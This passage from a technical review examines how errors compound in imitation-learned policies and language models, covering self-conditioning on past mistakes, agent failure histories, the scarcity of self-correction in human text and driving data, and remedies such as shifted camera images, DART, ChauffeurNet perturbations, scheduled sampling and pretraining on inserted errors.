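
This decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

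Larger models handled the length better. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which is stronger in larger models. This fits the argument from evidence about the author, but the experiment does not test it directly.

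Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which write out reasoning before each answer, did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete tasks instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

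Thinking step by step, as instructed, did not stop Gemma3 models from self-conditioning when their history contained flawed reasoning. Telling them to check their earlier totals helped at first, but the checks filled up their available input space, and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited from checking and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

### Errors that later steps inherit

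A wrong value can persist without making the model err more often. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a series of records and number each one, with thinking turned off. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model's numbers were still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. Those later steps would all be correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure, because each adds one to the previous number.

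This kind of error was easy to correct through the input. When Serval put the correct count before each new record, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The model could use the correct count when the input included it, but had not checked for mistakes on its own.

False statements can spread in a similar way. Sinha and colleagues relate their result to 2023 work by Zhang, Press and colleagues on how hallucinations "snowball", with one false claim leading to others. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), three models gave 600 answers to factual questions, and 128 stated a wrong fact and then built at least one further claim on it. The questions came from SimpleQA, a test that models often do badly on. An easier set tried earlier had produced almost no such errors, so the count does not apply to everyday questions.

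### Wrong drafts and reasoning models

Sinha and colleagues' result for thinking models does not extend to every task. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems together with wrong solutions to the same problems, and told the models to verify each solution before writing their own. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy changed as follows:

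| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 18% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 95% |

The stronger models lost little here, although GPT-5 lost about six points on two other sets of problems. Qwen3-32B belongs to the family that had not self-conditioned in the running-sum task, so the type of task probably explains much of the difference. In that task, a model could ignore its earlier answers and recompute the total from the words. A wrong draft, however, contains a complete approach to the problem the model has to solve.

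Most models still did worse when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. In the puzzle of making 24 from four numbers, their new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without seeing a draft. A model can therefore reject an answer and still reuse the approach behind it.

An error in a model's reasoning raises the risk of a wrong answer, but reasoning models often overcome it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests with errors inserted into the reasoning for school mathematics problems. Models of the R1 family reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases while leaving the error in place, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B explicitly recovered in 43% of the school problems and 82% of a harder set.

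### Error histories in agents

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs. They read annotations of failures in three benchmarks to find agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures in GAIA, which tests general assistants, 48% in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. These estimates come from a manual reading without a control group, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard.

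*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, which removes some differences in difficulty. It counted a tool call as off-path if no more than half of the successful runs used that tool. After one off-path call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path. However, a run that followed an unusual plan from the start would produce the same pattern, and the data do not separate the effect of the record of earlier calls from the effect of changes in the environment.

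In a more controlled experiment, reported in *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused agents in ALFWorld and inserted failed commands and their error messages into the history, without changing the simulated house or the number of remaining actions. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered the success rate, and the failures lowered it by only 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral text did.

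The difference was far larger in natural runs, where Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed commands and 6.7% of runs where failures made up at least 40% of the text. Most of that gap probably comes from harder tasks and agents that were already stuck. The controlled result is better evidence that the record of failures itself affects success, and it suggests that a few failures have a modest effect.

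In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) traced much of the harm in small models to copying. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, including a failed tool call and its error message in the text made the same call more likely. When the models had to choose among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the error message with a neutral reply still produced most of the increase, and Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the wording of the call. These models therefore repeated a particular action because it was already in the text, as a copycat driving policy does, rather than simply inferring that the text had a careless author.

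Earlier errors may also help a model recover from later ones. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors within agent runs where the agent had recovered from the earlier one. Agents recovered from 57% of the later errors overall, and from 76% when both errors were of the same type. They may have reused a correction that had worked, though some types of error may also be easier to fix.

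Agents often fail to act on evidence of their mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't be used to estimate how often agents use such evidence successfully.

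### Trimming the history

One way to keep past mistakes from misleading a model is to remove them from its input. Sinha and colleagues gave a Gemma3 model only the most recent turns of the running-sum task. The fewer turns it received, the longer it stayed accurate. The model could do without older turns because each new total depends only on the previous total and the next word. Removing older turns could hurt a coding agent, which may need a requirement that the user stated 50 turns earlier.

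Removing selected failures from the history can also help agents. Wang, An and colleagues found that deleting one failed command raised ALFWorld success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0. The two ranges come from different sets of runs. Deletion also shortens the history, so removing the errors may account for only part of the gain.

Gumaan found that deleting a failed call before retrying from the same point made small models repeat that exact call 2.6 times as often, without changing their success rate. A model that always picks its most probable action will pick the same one again when it receives the same input. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase in the call's probability and kept the information about the failure.

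An edited history can also contradict the state of the world. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had saved a wrong value while filling in a plan, such as the wrong meal for one day of the week, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With the original history, the models got 50% of the next few entries right. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the plan, the models got 44% right. Most of the drop came from entries other than the rewritten one, which the researchers could not explain. A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note.

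In a second experiment, agents operated simulated apps such as email. Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether a change to the app's database had actually happened and whether the history recorded it as a success or a failure. The table gives the share of tasks the agents completed.

| Message in the history | The change had not taken place | The change had taken place |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
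| Failure | 45% | 38% |

Agents did better when the message was true, even if it reported a failure. The two messages also differed in wording, which may account for part of the gap. False failure messages also led to duplicate actions. In tasks where the change had already added an entry to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message.

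## What human demonstrations leave out

A policy can learn from recordings how to correct its mistakes only if the recordings show someone correcting mistakes. By 1990, ALVINN was learning from a human driver instead of artificial road images, which raised the problem Pomerleau had foreseen. Pomerleau explains in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there.

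Long straight roads caused a related problem. ALVINN trained while the person drove, and after many similar images of straight road it could lose its ability to steer through curves. Pomerleau traced both problems to training data that did not represent the whole task. The next section describes his remedy for the first problem, which was to alter the camera images.

To address the second problem, the network trained on a store of 200 images, in which 15 new images regularly replaced 15 old ones. In the version that Pomerleau describes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, ten of the discarded images were those the network already handled best, so that images of straight road could not crowd out everything else. The other five were picked at random, because discarding only the images the network handled best would have let the store fill up with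 images it could not learn, from moments when the driver briefly steered the wrong way.

Human mistakes are of limited use as training data. If a driver drifts to the right and then steers back, the recording contains the steering that caused the drift as well as the recovery, and behaviour cloning copies both.

### How average loss weights rare situations

Behaviour cloning minimises the average loss over all training examples. If a share $f$ of them shows recovery, that average is

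$$L=(1-f)\,L_{\text{ordinary}}+f\,L_{\text{recovery}}$$

Suppose that in 20 of a million frames of driving, the driver is returning to the lane after drifting out of it, so the fraction $f$ of recovery frames is 0.00002. Steering errors of 0.5 in all 20 frames, on a scale from −1 to 1, would add only 0.00001 to a policy's average error. Reducing the average error on the other frames from 0.01300 to 0.01299 would offset this, although a passenger would not notice the improvement.

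The weight $f$ depends on how often the driver had to recover, not on how often the policy will have to. If the policy is out of its lane in one frame out of 100, it needs to recover 500 times as often as the driver did. The loss also doesn't account for how much harm an error can cause. An error of 0.01 on a straight road is harmless, while a failure to return to the lane may end in a crash.

The low weight of recovery frames slows learning, since only about one in 200 random batches of 256 frames contains one, but a large enough network can still fit both the rare frames and the ordinary ones. The bigger obstacle is how little the 20 recovery frames cover. At Kieto's rate of 20 decisions a second, they last one second, out of nearly 14 hours of driving in the full million frames. Counting the recovery frames 1,000 times each would raise their share of the loss to about 2%, but the network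 would still have only one second of recovery to learn from, at one speed and on one piece of road.

Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary driving. Waymo's end-to-end driving benchmark focuses on rare, safety-critical events, which make up less than 0.03% of daily driving according to *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025). Recoveries from the driver's own mistakes are presumably rarer still.

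### Errors and corrections in human text

Finished prose seldom contains its drafts. A writer who notices a mistake usually deletes it, so readers see neither the mistake nor the correction. Other kinds of writing preserve more:

| Kind of text | Mistake visible? | Who usually corrects it? | Search for the mistake visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published article | seldom | the author, before publication | no |
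| Forum thread | yes | another user | sometimes |
| Marked homework | yes | the teacher | sometimes |
| Code history | yes | the same programmer or a colleague, later | seldom |
| Debugging log | yes | the person working on the problem | yes |

An agent in the middle of a task needs examples in which someone makes a mistake, notices it without help and changes their approach, as in a debugging log. A code history may show that a programmer changed "<" to "<=", but not the hour they spent finding the line. A forum thread shows how to correct someone else's mistake rather than one's own.

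Editing also distorts what a model learns about correcting mistakes. Suppose writers make 100 mistakes and notice 90. They silently delete 89 and leave one on the page with an explicit correction. The published text then contains 11 mistakes, ten of which the writers never noticed. The writers corrected 90% of their mistakes, but only 9% of the mistakes in the published text are followed by a correction. A model that predicts this text perfectly will leave most of its own mistakes uncorrected.

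Self-correction is also uncommon in counts from real text. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify 200,000 random documents from two collections of mathematical web text. Verification (explicitly checking a result) and backtracking (abandoning a failing approach) were both infrequent. Mathematics should favour self-correction, because results are easy to check. Code histories and debugging logs may contain more corrections, but the study did not cover them.

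After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on example conversations, which are even more polished. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In five common fine-tuning sets, the median example contained none, and the 95th-percentile example contained one. In two sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. The measure is rough, since "However" often introduces a contrast instead of a correction, but that can't explain such a large difference. Much of the self-correction in newer models' training data therefore comes from other models, not from people.

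A small share of a very large collection can still be a lot of text. One version of OLMo-2, an open language model, trained on 4 trillion tokens. If self-corrections made up 0.01% of them, the model would have seen 400 million tokens of self-correction. By contrast, if 0.002% of Kieto's 236,882 driving windows showed recovery, there would be about five. A language model may thus have enough examples to learn how to correct itself, but still rarely do it because people rarely correct themselves in the text it imitates.

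### Self-correction after pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested this on 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining. The researchers gave each checkpoint a question and some reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait,", and had it continue. In one condition, they had put errors into correct reasoning, mostly with the help of stronger models. In the other, the reasoning was the tested model's own failed attempt.

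The tests paired model checkpoints with six sets of tasks in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, for a total of 240 combinations. The models overcame at least one error from another source in 231 combinations and at least one of their own in 154. Even a 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 198 billion tokens sometimes corrected errors. Some ability to self-correct therefore develops before any fine-tuning or training with rewards.

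The gap between 231 and 154 probably exaggerates how much harder it is for a model to correct its own errors than inserted ones. The tests of self-correction used only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong, so they were harder. They were also much smaller. In one set of school mathematics problems, the largest models faced 9,070 inserted errors but only 68 of their own. A model that corrects 1% of errors is almost certain to correct at least one of 9,070, but has only about an even chance with 68.

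Longer training helped more with errors from other sources than with the models' own. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of training compute averaged 0.76 for errors from other sources, but ranged from 0.09 to 0.69 across task sets for the models' own. Models also explicitly remarked on their own errors more often with more training, and this trend was more consistent, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.88. On one set of code problems, the models could point out their errors earlier in training than they could fix them.

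The word "Wait," also helped the models, since in human writing it often comes just before a correction. Without such a prompt, pretrained models rarely reconsider. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B reconsidered its work in about three of its answers to 500 mathematics problems (0.6%). When they gave it reasoning written by a fine-tuned version of the same model, cut off just before that version had written "wait", it reconsidered in 18.6% of cases. The style of that reasoning may explain part of the increase, but the pretrained model was evidently more capable of reconsidering than its usual behaviour suggested.

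Gandhi and colleagues found that pretrained models of similar size differ widely in how often they check their work and backtrack. In Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, Qwen-2.5-3B did both far more often than Llama-3.2-3B. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B backtracked little. After the same training with rewards, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

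To test whether pretraining text could cause such a difference, Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that contained verification, backtracking and two other problem-solving habits. They had a language model rewrite the pages as questions, thoughts and answers. After training on 8.3 million tokens of this text and then training with rewards, Llama-3.2-3B did about as well as Qwen. A control version, trained on rewritten pages with few of these habits, improved little. Human text contains useful examples of self-correction, but someone may have to find them and increase their share of the training data.

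### Correcting others and correcting oneself

Essential AI's two conditions used different errors. Tsui made a closer comparison by giving 14 models without a reasoning phase the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The *self-correction blind spot* is the percentage by which a model's success rate falls when the error is in its own reply rather than the user's message. A model with a success rate of 80% for errors in user messages and 28% for the same errors in its own replies would have a blind spot of 65%. The models' average was 64.5%.

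The models were able to correct many of these errors, because they did so when the user had made them. Adding "Wait" after an error in the model's own reply reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the average does not describe the strongest current models.

Human text could produce this difference. People often reply to someone else's wrong answer with a correction, but they seldom contradict the sentence they have just written. A model that imitates both patterns will correct a user and continue from its own mistake. Tsui likewise blames fine-tuning data that favour polished, error-free answers. Training one of the models on text with many corrections shrank its blind spot, which supports this explanation but doesn't show that the lack of such data was the only cause. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive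 Generation* (2026) points out that methods which improve self-correction don't explain why generating a token makes a model less able to detect an error in it.

Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to ordinary use. First, a model starts a new reply after a user's error but is in the middle of a reply after its own, and Tsui could not separate the effect of position from that of authorship. Second, the errors were artificial. When Tsui gave models a user's message containing errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For most natural errors, a lack of knowledge may therefore matter as much as the blind spot.

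### When the expert sees more than the learner

Demonstrations can also leave out information the expert acted on. Suppose a simulated expert knows the position of every pedestrian, including those behind parked vans, and one van in 100 hides a pedestrian who is about to step out. The expert brakes for that van and drives past the other 99 at full speed. To a student with only a camera, all 100 vans look the same. If the student learns the probability of braking, it will brake at random for one van in 100. A careful driver with the same view would slow down at every van, but the demonstrations contain no examples of this.

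Nguyen and colleagues studied this problem in the CARLA simulator. Their students learned from PDM-Lite, a rule-based driving program with exact information about the simulated world. They identified three differences between the expert's information and the student's, and reduced each of them:

| Difference | Expert had | Student had | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | all road users, even hidden ones | what its sensors detected | the expert ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's view |
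| Uncertainty | exact speeds and accelerations | estimates from sensor data | the expert brakes near visible hazards, leaves more room when turning across traffic, and slows down at night and in heavy rain |
| Intent | the full route | one target point ahead | the student receives the previous, current and next target points |

The first two changes produced a new expert, called LEAD. Nguyen and colleagues then trained the same student design separately on equal amounts of driving from the old and new experts. On Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about two kilometres each, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 with the new expert. Both experts scored 73, so the student improved because the new expert was easier to copy, not because it drove better.

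On Bench2Drive's much shorter routes, the student's score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. Each infraction multiplies the driving score by a penalty, so even a constant rate of infractions lowers the score more on a longer route. The larger gain on long routes therefore does not by itself show that errors compounded less.

The third difference affected how the student recovered from drift. With only one target point, the student tended to steer straight at it, even into an adjacent lane with an obstacle in the way. But steering at the point also brought the car back after it had left its route, which the student had no recovery demonstrations to learn from. Nguyen and colleagues gave the student more target points and changed the part of the network that processed them, which raised its score on Longest6 v2 further, to 42.1. Most kinds of infraction became rarer, but the car deviated from its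 route more often because it no longer turned sharply back towards the target.

With more data, more sensors and a larger network, the best student scored 62, still 11 points below its expert. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to compounding errors and the student's failure to recover after leaving the route, though they did not measure how much each contributes. They also leave open whether their approach would work with human demonstrations. An engineer can program an expert to ignore pedestrians the car's camera misses, but cannot ask a human driver to do the same.

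### Unstated knowledge in text

A mathematician may try three substitutions that fail before finding one that works, but the published proof contains only the last. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They had GPT-4o-mini add the missing background knowledge and reasoning to mathematical web text, then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the result. It solved 25.4% of the problems on a standard mathematics test, compared with 5.7% after training on the original text.

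Much of this gain may come from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge and style, because training on synthetic step-by-step paraphrases of the text gave 19.4%. But in another experiment, a small model wrote the missing thoughts itself after a little initial supervision, and it also improved over three rounds of training.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the LEAD one, because it varied what the expert could see. A reasoning model solved 100 difficult problems with different amounts of help. The last column counts words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

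| Help in the prompt | Correct answers | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt or checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A correct solution with its full reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When given a full solution with its reasoning, the model had little reason to express doubt. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on 800 correct answers, written either without help or with the solution in view. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8%, a copy trained on the unaided answers scored 51.0%, and a copy trained on the aided answers scored 20.2%. All the training answers were correct, but the aided ones showed a confidence that the copy trained on them could not justify. The aided answers were also about a sixth as long, so the comparison alone cannot separate the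 effect of expressing less doubt from that of shorter reasoning.

Training on the student's own output does not remove this difference in information. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had student models write their own reasoning and learn from a teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher was a copy of the same model that could also see a reference solution. After this training, 66.7% of one student's answers contained phrases such as "the provided solution", although it had not been given one. Before training, the figure was 13.6%, which probably reflects harmless matches, since the list of phrases searched for included "the user said". The student's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell from 59.4% to 52.5%.

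Chen and colleagues then changed the teacher's internal activations so that it referred to the solution less and reconsidered more. A student trained with this teacher used such phrases in 13.1% of its answers, and its accuracy rose to 61.1%. The student that lost accuracy had used words of hesitation about as often per 1,000 tokens as the original model, so a policy can sound as cautious as before and still have learned to rely on information it does not have.

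## Training on artificial mistakes and their corrections

If human drivers never show how to return to the middle of the road, an engineer can create examples artificially. Each example needs an input that shows the car out of position and the action a good driver would take there. For a car that has drifted sideways, the engineer can calculate both using geometry. For text, it is easy to put a mistake into the input but often hard to say what the right next word would be.

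### Shifted camera images

Pomerleau first considered having the driver swerve on purpose, so that ALVINN could be trained on the steering that corrected the swerve. In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau gives two reasons for rejecting this. The driver would have had to switch learning off while leaving the road and on again while returning, or the network would have learned to swerve off the road too. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different places, which takes time and is dangerous in traffic.

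Software altered each camera image to show the road as it would look from another position. In an early version, Pomerleau made seven copies shifted to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 25 cm. He describes another version that used 14 random combinations of a shift of up to 1.25 metres and a rotation of up to 6 degrees. The software treated the ground as flat and used the camera's known position to calculate which point on the ground each pixel showed and where that point would appear from the new position.

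Each altered image also needed a new steering label. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was steering towards a point a fixed distance ahead, and that the right action from the new position was to steer towards the same point. Suppose this point is $l$ metres ahead of the displaced car and $d$ metres to one side. The car then has to follow a circular arc of radius

$$r=\frac{l^2+d^2}{2d}$$

The formula follows from Pythagoras' theorem, $r^2=l^2+(r-d)^2$, because the centre of the circle is $r$ metres to the side of the car. If the target is 25 metres ahead on a straight road, a car shifted by one metre needs to follow an arc of radius 313 metres. Pomerleau set $l$ to the distance the car covers in two to three seconds, and found that the resulting corrections were similar to those people make at 50 km/h.

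Artificial mistakes can contain traces that a policy learns to use instead of the road. Shifting an image to simulate a mistake leaves a strip that the camera never recorded, and Pomerleau's first way of filling it smeared the lane markings sideways. The length of the smear depended on the size of the shift, so it predicted the steering label, and the network learned to rely on it. On the road there were no smears, and the network drove badly. When Pomerleau instead extended the markings in the direction of travel, the steering error on 100 real images fell by 37%.

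Pomerleau then compared three networks on 100 metres of bicycle path. The first, trained without altered images, drove off the path. The second, trained with them, stayed on the path but averaged 29 cm to the right of the centre, with a standard deviation of 63 cm. Adding the store of 200 earlier images for the third network reduced these figures to 3 cm and 15 cm. However, the training drive had ended in a long right turn, and Pomerleau attributes the first network's failure to a bias towards turning right. The altered images helped, but the test can't show how much of the improvement came from learning to recover and how much came from more varied data.

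### Side cameras and noise in the controls

In 2016, engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA used additional cameras mounted to the sides of the central one. The left camera recorded roughly what the central camera would see if the car were further to the left. The engineers labeled that image with the driver's steering command plus a correction to the right. The side cameras provided real images for their own positions, but the engineers still had to calculate the correction and alter images to cover other positions.

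*DART*, a method that Michael Laskey and colleagues published in 2017, also gets its labels from the expert. It adds random noise to the expert's commands during the task. Suppose a driver holds the wheel straight, at 0, but the system turns it to 0.05. The car drifts right, and the driver responds with −0.04. The recording contains the driver's commands, 0 and −0.04, but not the noise, so behaviour cloning learns the correction without learning the drift. Nobody has to switch learning on and off.

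Too little noise hardly moves the car off its usual path, and too much may leave the expert unable to drive, so *DART* estimates the size of the learner's errors and sets the noise to match. This produces the spread-out expert data described in an earlier section, with which rollout error can grow only linearly. Because the noise actually pushes the car off course, the method is easier to use in a simulator than in traffic.

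### Perturbed paths in ChauffeurNet

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a Waymo policy that receives a drawing of the scene from above and outputs a path for the next two seconds. Even with about 60 days of recorded driving, a policy trained only to imitate it got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

To create examples of recovery, they took recorded paths, moved a point near the middle of each by up to half a metre along each axis, and turned the car at that point by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the new point and the original start and end, and discarded curves too sharp to drive. Since the input was a drawing, software could redraw it from the new position without generating camera images.

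Some of the new paths hit other vehicles or left the road. Bansal and colleagues kept these paths and added losses that penalise a predicted path for overlapping other road users or leaving the road. Recordings of careful drivers contain no collisions, so without the new paths these losses would have had little effect after the early stages of training.

To find out which changes mattered, they trained five versions and started each one out of position near a curve, in 20 variations.

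| Version | Training | Share of recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | imitation only | 0% |
| M1 | M0 plus perturbed paths | 50% |
| M2 | M1 plus losses for collisions, leaving the road and similar errors | 50% |
| M3 | M2 with half the weight on imitation | 100% |
| M4 | M2 with the imitation loss switched off for a random half of the examples | 100% |

M0 predicted the human path more accurately than M4 on 10,000 ordinary recorded examples, although M0 never recovered from a displacement and M4 always did. When the recorded examples were perturbed, M0 did worse than M1. An open-loop test that includes displaced cars can therefore reveal a failure to recover.

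Training on perturbed paths was not enough for every situation. With a car parked at the roadside, M4 hit it in 10% of the 20 variations, and the other versions each hit it in about half. M3 did better than M4 behind a slow car, because M4 sometimes tried to pass it and grazed the edge of the road. With so few variations, small differences between versions may be due to chance.

### Where the correct label comes from

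All these methods work because a displaced car has a correct action that someone can calculate or observe. The car's displacement consists of a distance and an angle, so a modest number of examples can cover the likely cases. The goal of returning to the lane also stays the same however the car was displaced.

The label is less reliable when other people are involved. If software moves a car half a metre towards the next lane, the recorded traffic does not react, although a real driver in that lane might have braked. Bansal and colleagues expect merging and other highly interactive manoeuvres to need exploration in a simulator.

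Some text tasks, such as Amit and colleagues' DNA task, also have a correct label after any mistake. Bengio and colleagues tested their method on a form of speech recognition in which each label belongs to its own short slice of audio. They also describe an earlier method for parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure) in which a program adjusts the target to account for the parser's earlier decisions. The program supplies corrected targets for a parser, as Pomerleau's steering formula does for a car.

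Ordinary prose has no comparable rule. A misplaced word can change the grammar, the meaning or the subject of a sentence, and there may be many good ways to continue.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues' scheduled sampling trains a model on some of its own output without asking anyone how to continue from it. For each prediction, it randomly uses either the true previous token or one the model generated as input. Early in training, it nearly always uses the true token, and the share of generated tokens then rises. The label is always the next token of the original text.

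Suppose the original sentence is "The film won two major awards", and the model generates "an" instead of "two", then "award" instead of "major".

| Input | Label from the original | A sensible continuation |
|---|---|---|
| The film won | two | two, an |
| The film won an | major | award, Oscar |
| The film won an award | awards | for, in |

Training then teaches the model to write "The film won an award awards". If the model had generated "three" instead of "two", the label "major" would still have been fine. The original label works only when the model's word fits the original sentence, much as the driver's original command works only if the car has hardly moved.

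The researcher Ferenc Huszár objected in 2015 that the method is inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited data would not lead it to the true distribution of text. Schmidt repeats the objection that it violates the framework of likelihood training. A two-word text is enough to show why. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that the first word in the input is the true one, and suppose the model has already learned how often each first word occurs. When the model generates the first word $a$ itself, the label comes from a randomly chosen document that may have started differently. The best prediction for the second word $b$ is then

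$$\pi(b\mid a)=\lambda\,P(b\mid a)+(1-\lambda)\,P(b)$$

where $P$ is the true distribution. If half the documents are "Paris, France" and half are "Rome, Italy", the correct probability of "France" after "Paris" is 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, training leads to 0.75, and with $\lambda=0$ it leads to 0.5. In the last case the model ignores the previous word entirely, because the label no longer depends on it.

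The method nevertheless improved image captions in Bengio and colleagues' experiments, as measured by standard scores for overlap with human-written captions.

| Previous word during training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| always true | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| increasingly the model's own | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| increasingly a random word | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| always the model's own | 11.2 | – |

Training gave poor results when the previous word was always the model's own. This fits Huszár's objection, although Bengio and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of learning from a new model's nearly random output. Using random words instead of the model's own also produced about a fifth of the BLEU-4 gain and half of the CIDEr gain. A model cannot learn about its own typical errors from random words, so part of the benefit probably comes from making it rely less on the previous word. A caption model can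 do this because it can also use the picture to decide what to write.

Scheduled sampling also raised parsing accuracy from 86.5 to 88.1 on a 100-point scale, although most sentences have only one correct parse and the model already made few errors. Bengio and colleagues had only 40,000 training sentences for this task, and could not tell whether the method reduced exposure bias or ordinary overfitting.

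### Pretraining on errors and corrections

Another approach is to write the correction into the training text. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with computer-generated mathematics problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a school. Each quantity depends on others, and the most common mistake is to start calculating one before the quantities it depends on are known.

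A program can recognise this mistake with certainty, so it can insert the mistake and label it correctly. Before each step of a correct solution, Ye and colleagues' program had a fixed chance of inserting the start of a step that was not yet possible, followed by a marker meaning "go back". For example, a solution might begin to define the total number of backpacks, go back, and define the number of classrooms first.

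The models were trained from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested on problems with 23. They all trained on the same number of tokens, so training sets with more errors contained fewer problems. The last column shows the results when the training loss leaves out the inserted errors.

| Chance of an inserted error | Accuracy | Accuracy with errors left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|
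| 0 | 78.3% | – |
| 5% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| 10% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 93.2% |

The models had to learn more than how to detect mistakes. Ye and colleagues took a model trained only on correct solutions and used a small classifier to predict from its internal state whether a step was possible yet. The classifier was right 99% of the time overall, but recognised only about 60% of the mistakes the model made. When the model went back and tried again after each detected mistake, accuracy rose by only about two points.

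Inserting errors is harder when no program can identify them. As a simpler substitute, Ye and colleagues copied the start of a randomly chosen later step from the same solution and marked it as an error. With a 10% chance of insertion, accuracy was 88.3%, higher than with real errors inserted at the same rate. With a 50% chance, accuracy fell to 54.7%, far below that of the model trained without errors. Some of the copied steps were already valid where they were inserted, so the model was trained to go back from a correct step. These wrong labels may explain the drop, though Ye and colleagues did not isolate their effect.

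The experiment covers an easy form of recovery, in which the correction always comes before the model has calculated anything from the mistake. This is like a driver correcting the steering before the car leaves its lane. The experiment does not show that a model could recover after building ten further steps on a wrong result.

Adding the same kind of data after pretraining worked less well. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on correct solutions and trained it further with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With a 20% chance of an inserted error, accuracy stayed below the original 78.3% in nearly every version. Updating all the weights raised accuracy to 88.6% but required as much additional training as the original pretraining.

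Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should include corrections in pretraining. That advice may be too strong for ordinary language models, because the human text they are trained on already contains some corrections, while the training text for Ye and colleagues' model had none. Essential AI found that ordinary models can sometimes correct errors before any fine-tuning.

### Returning from an unsafe opening

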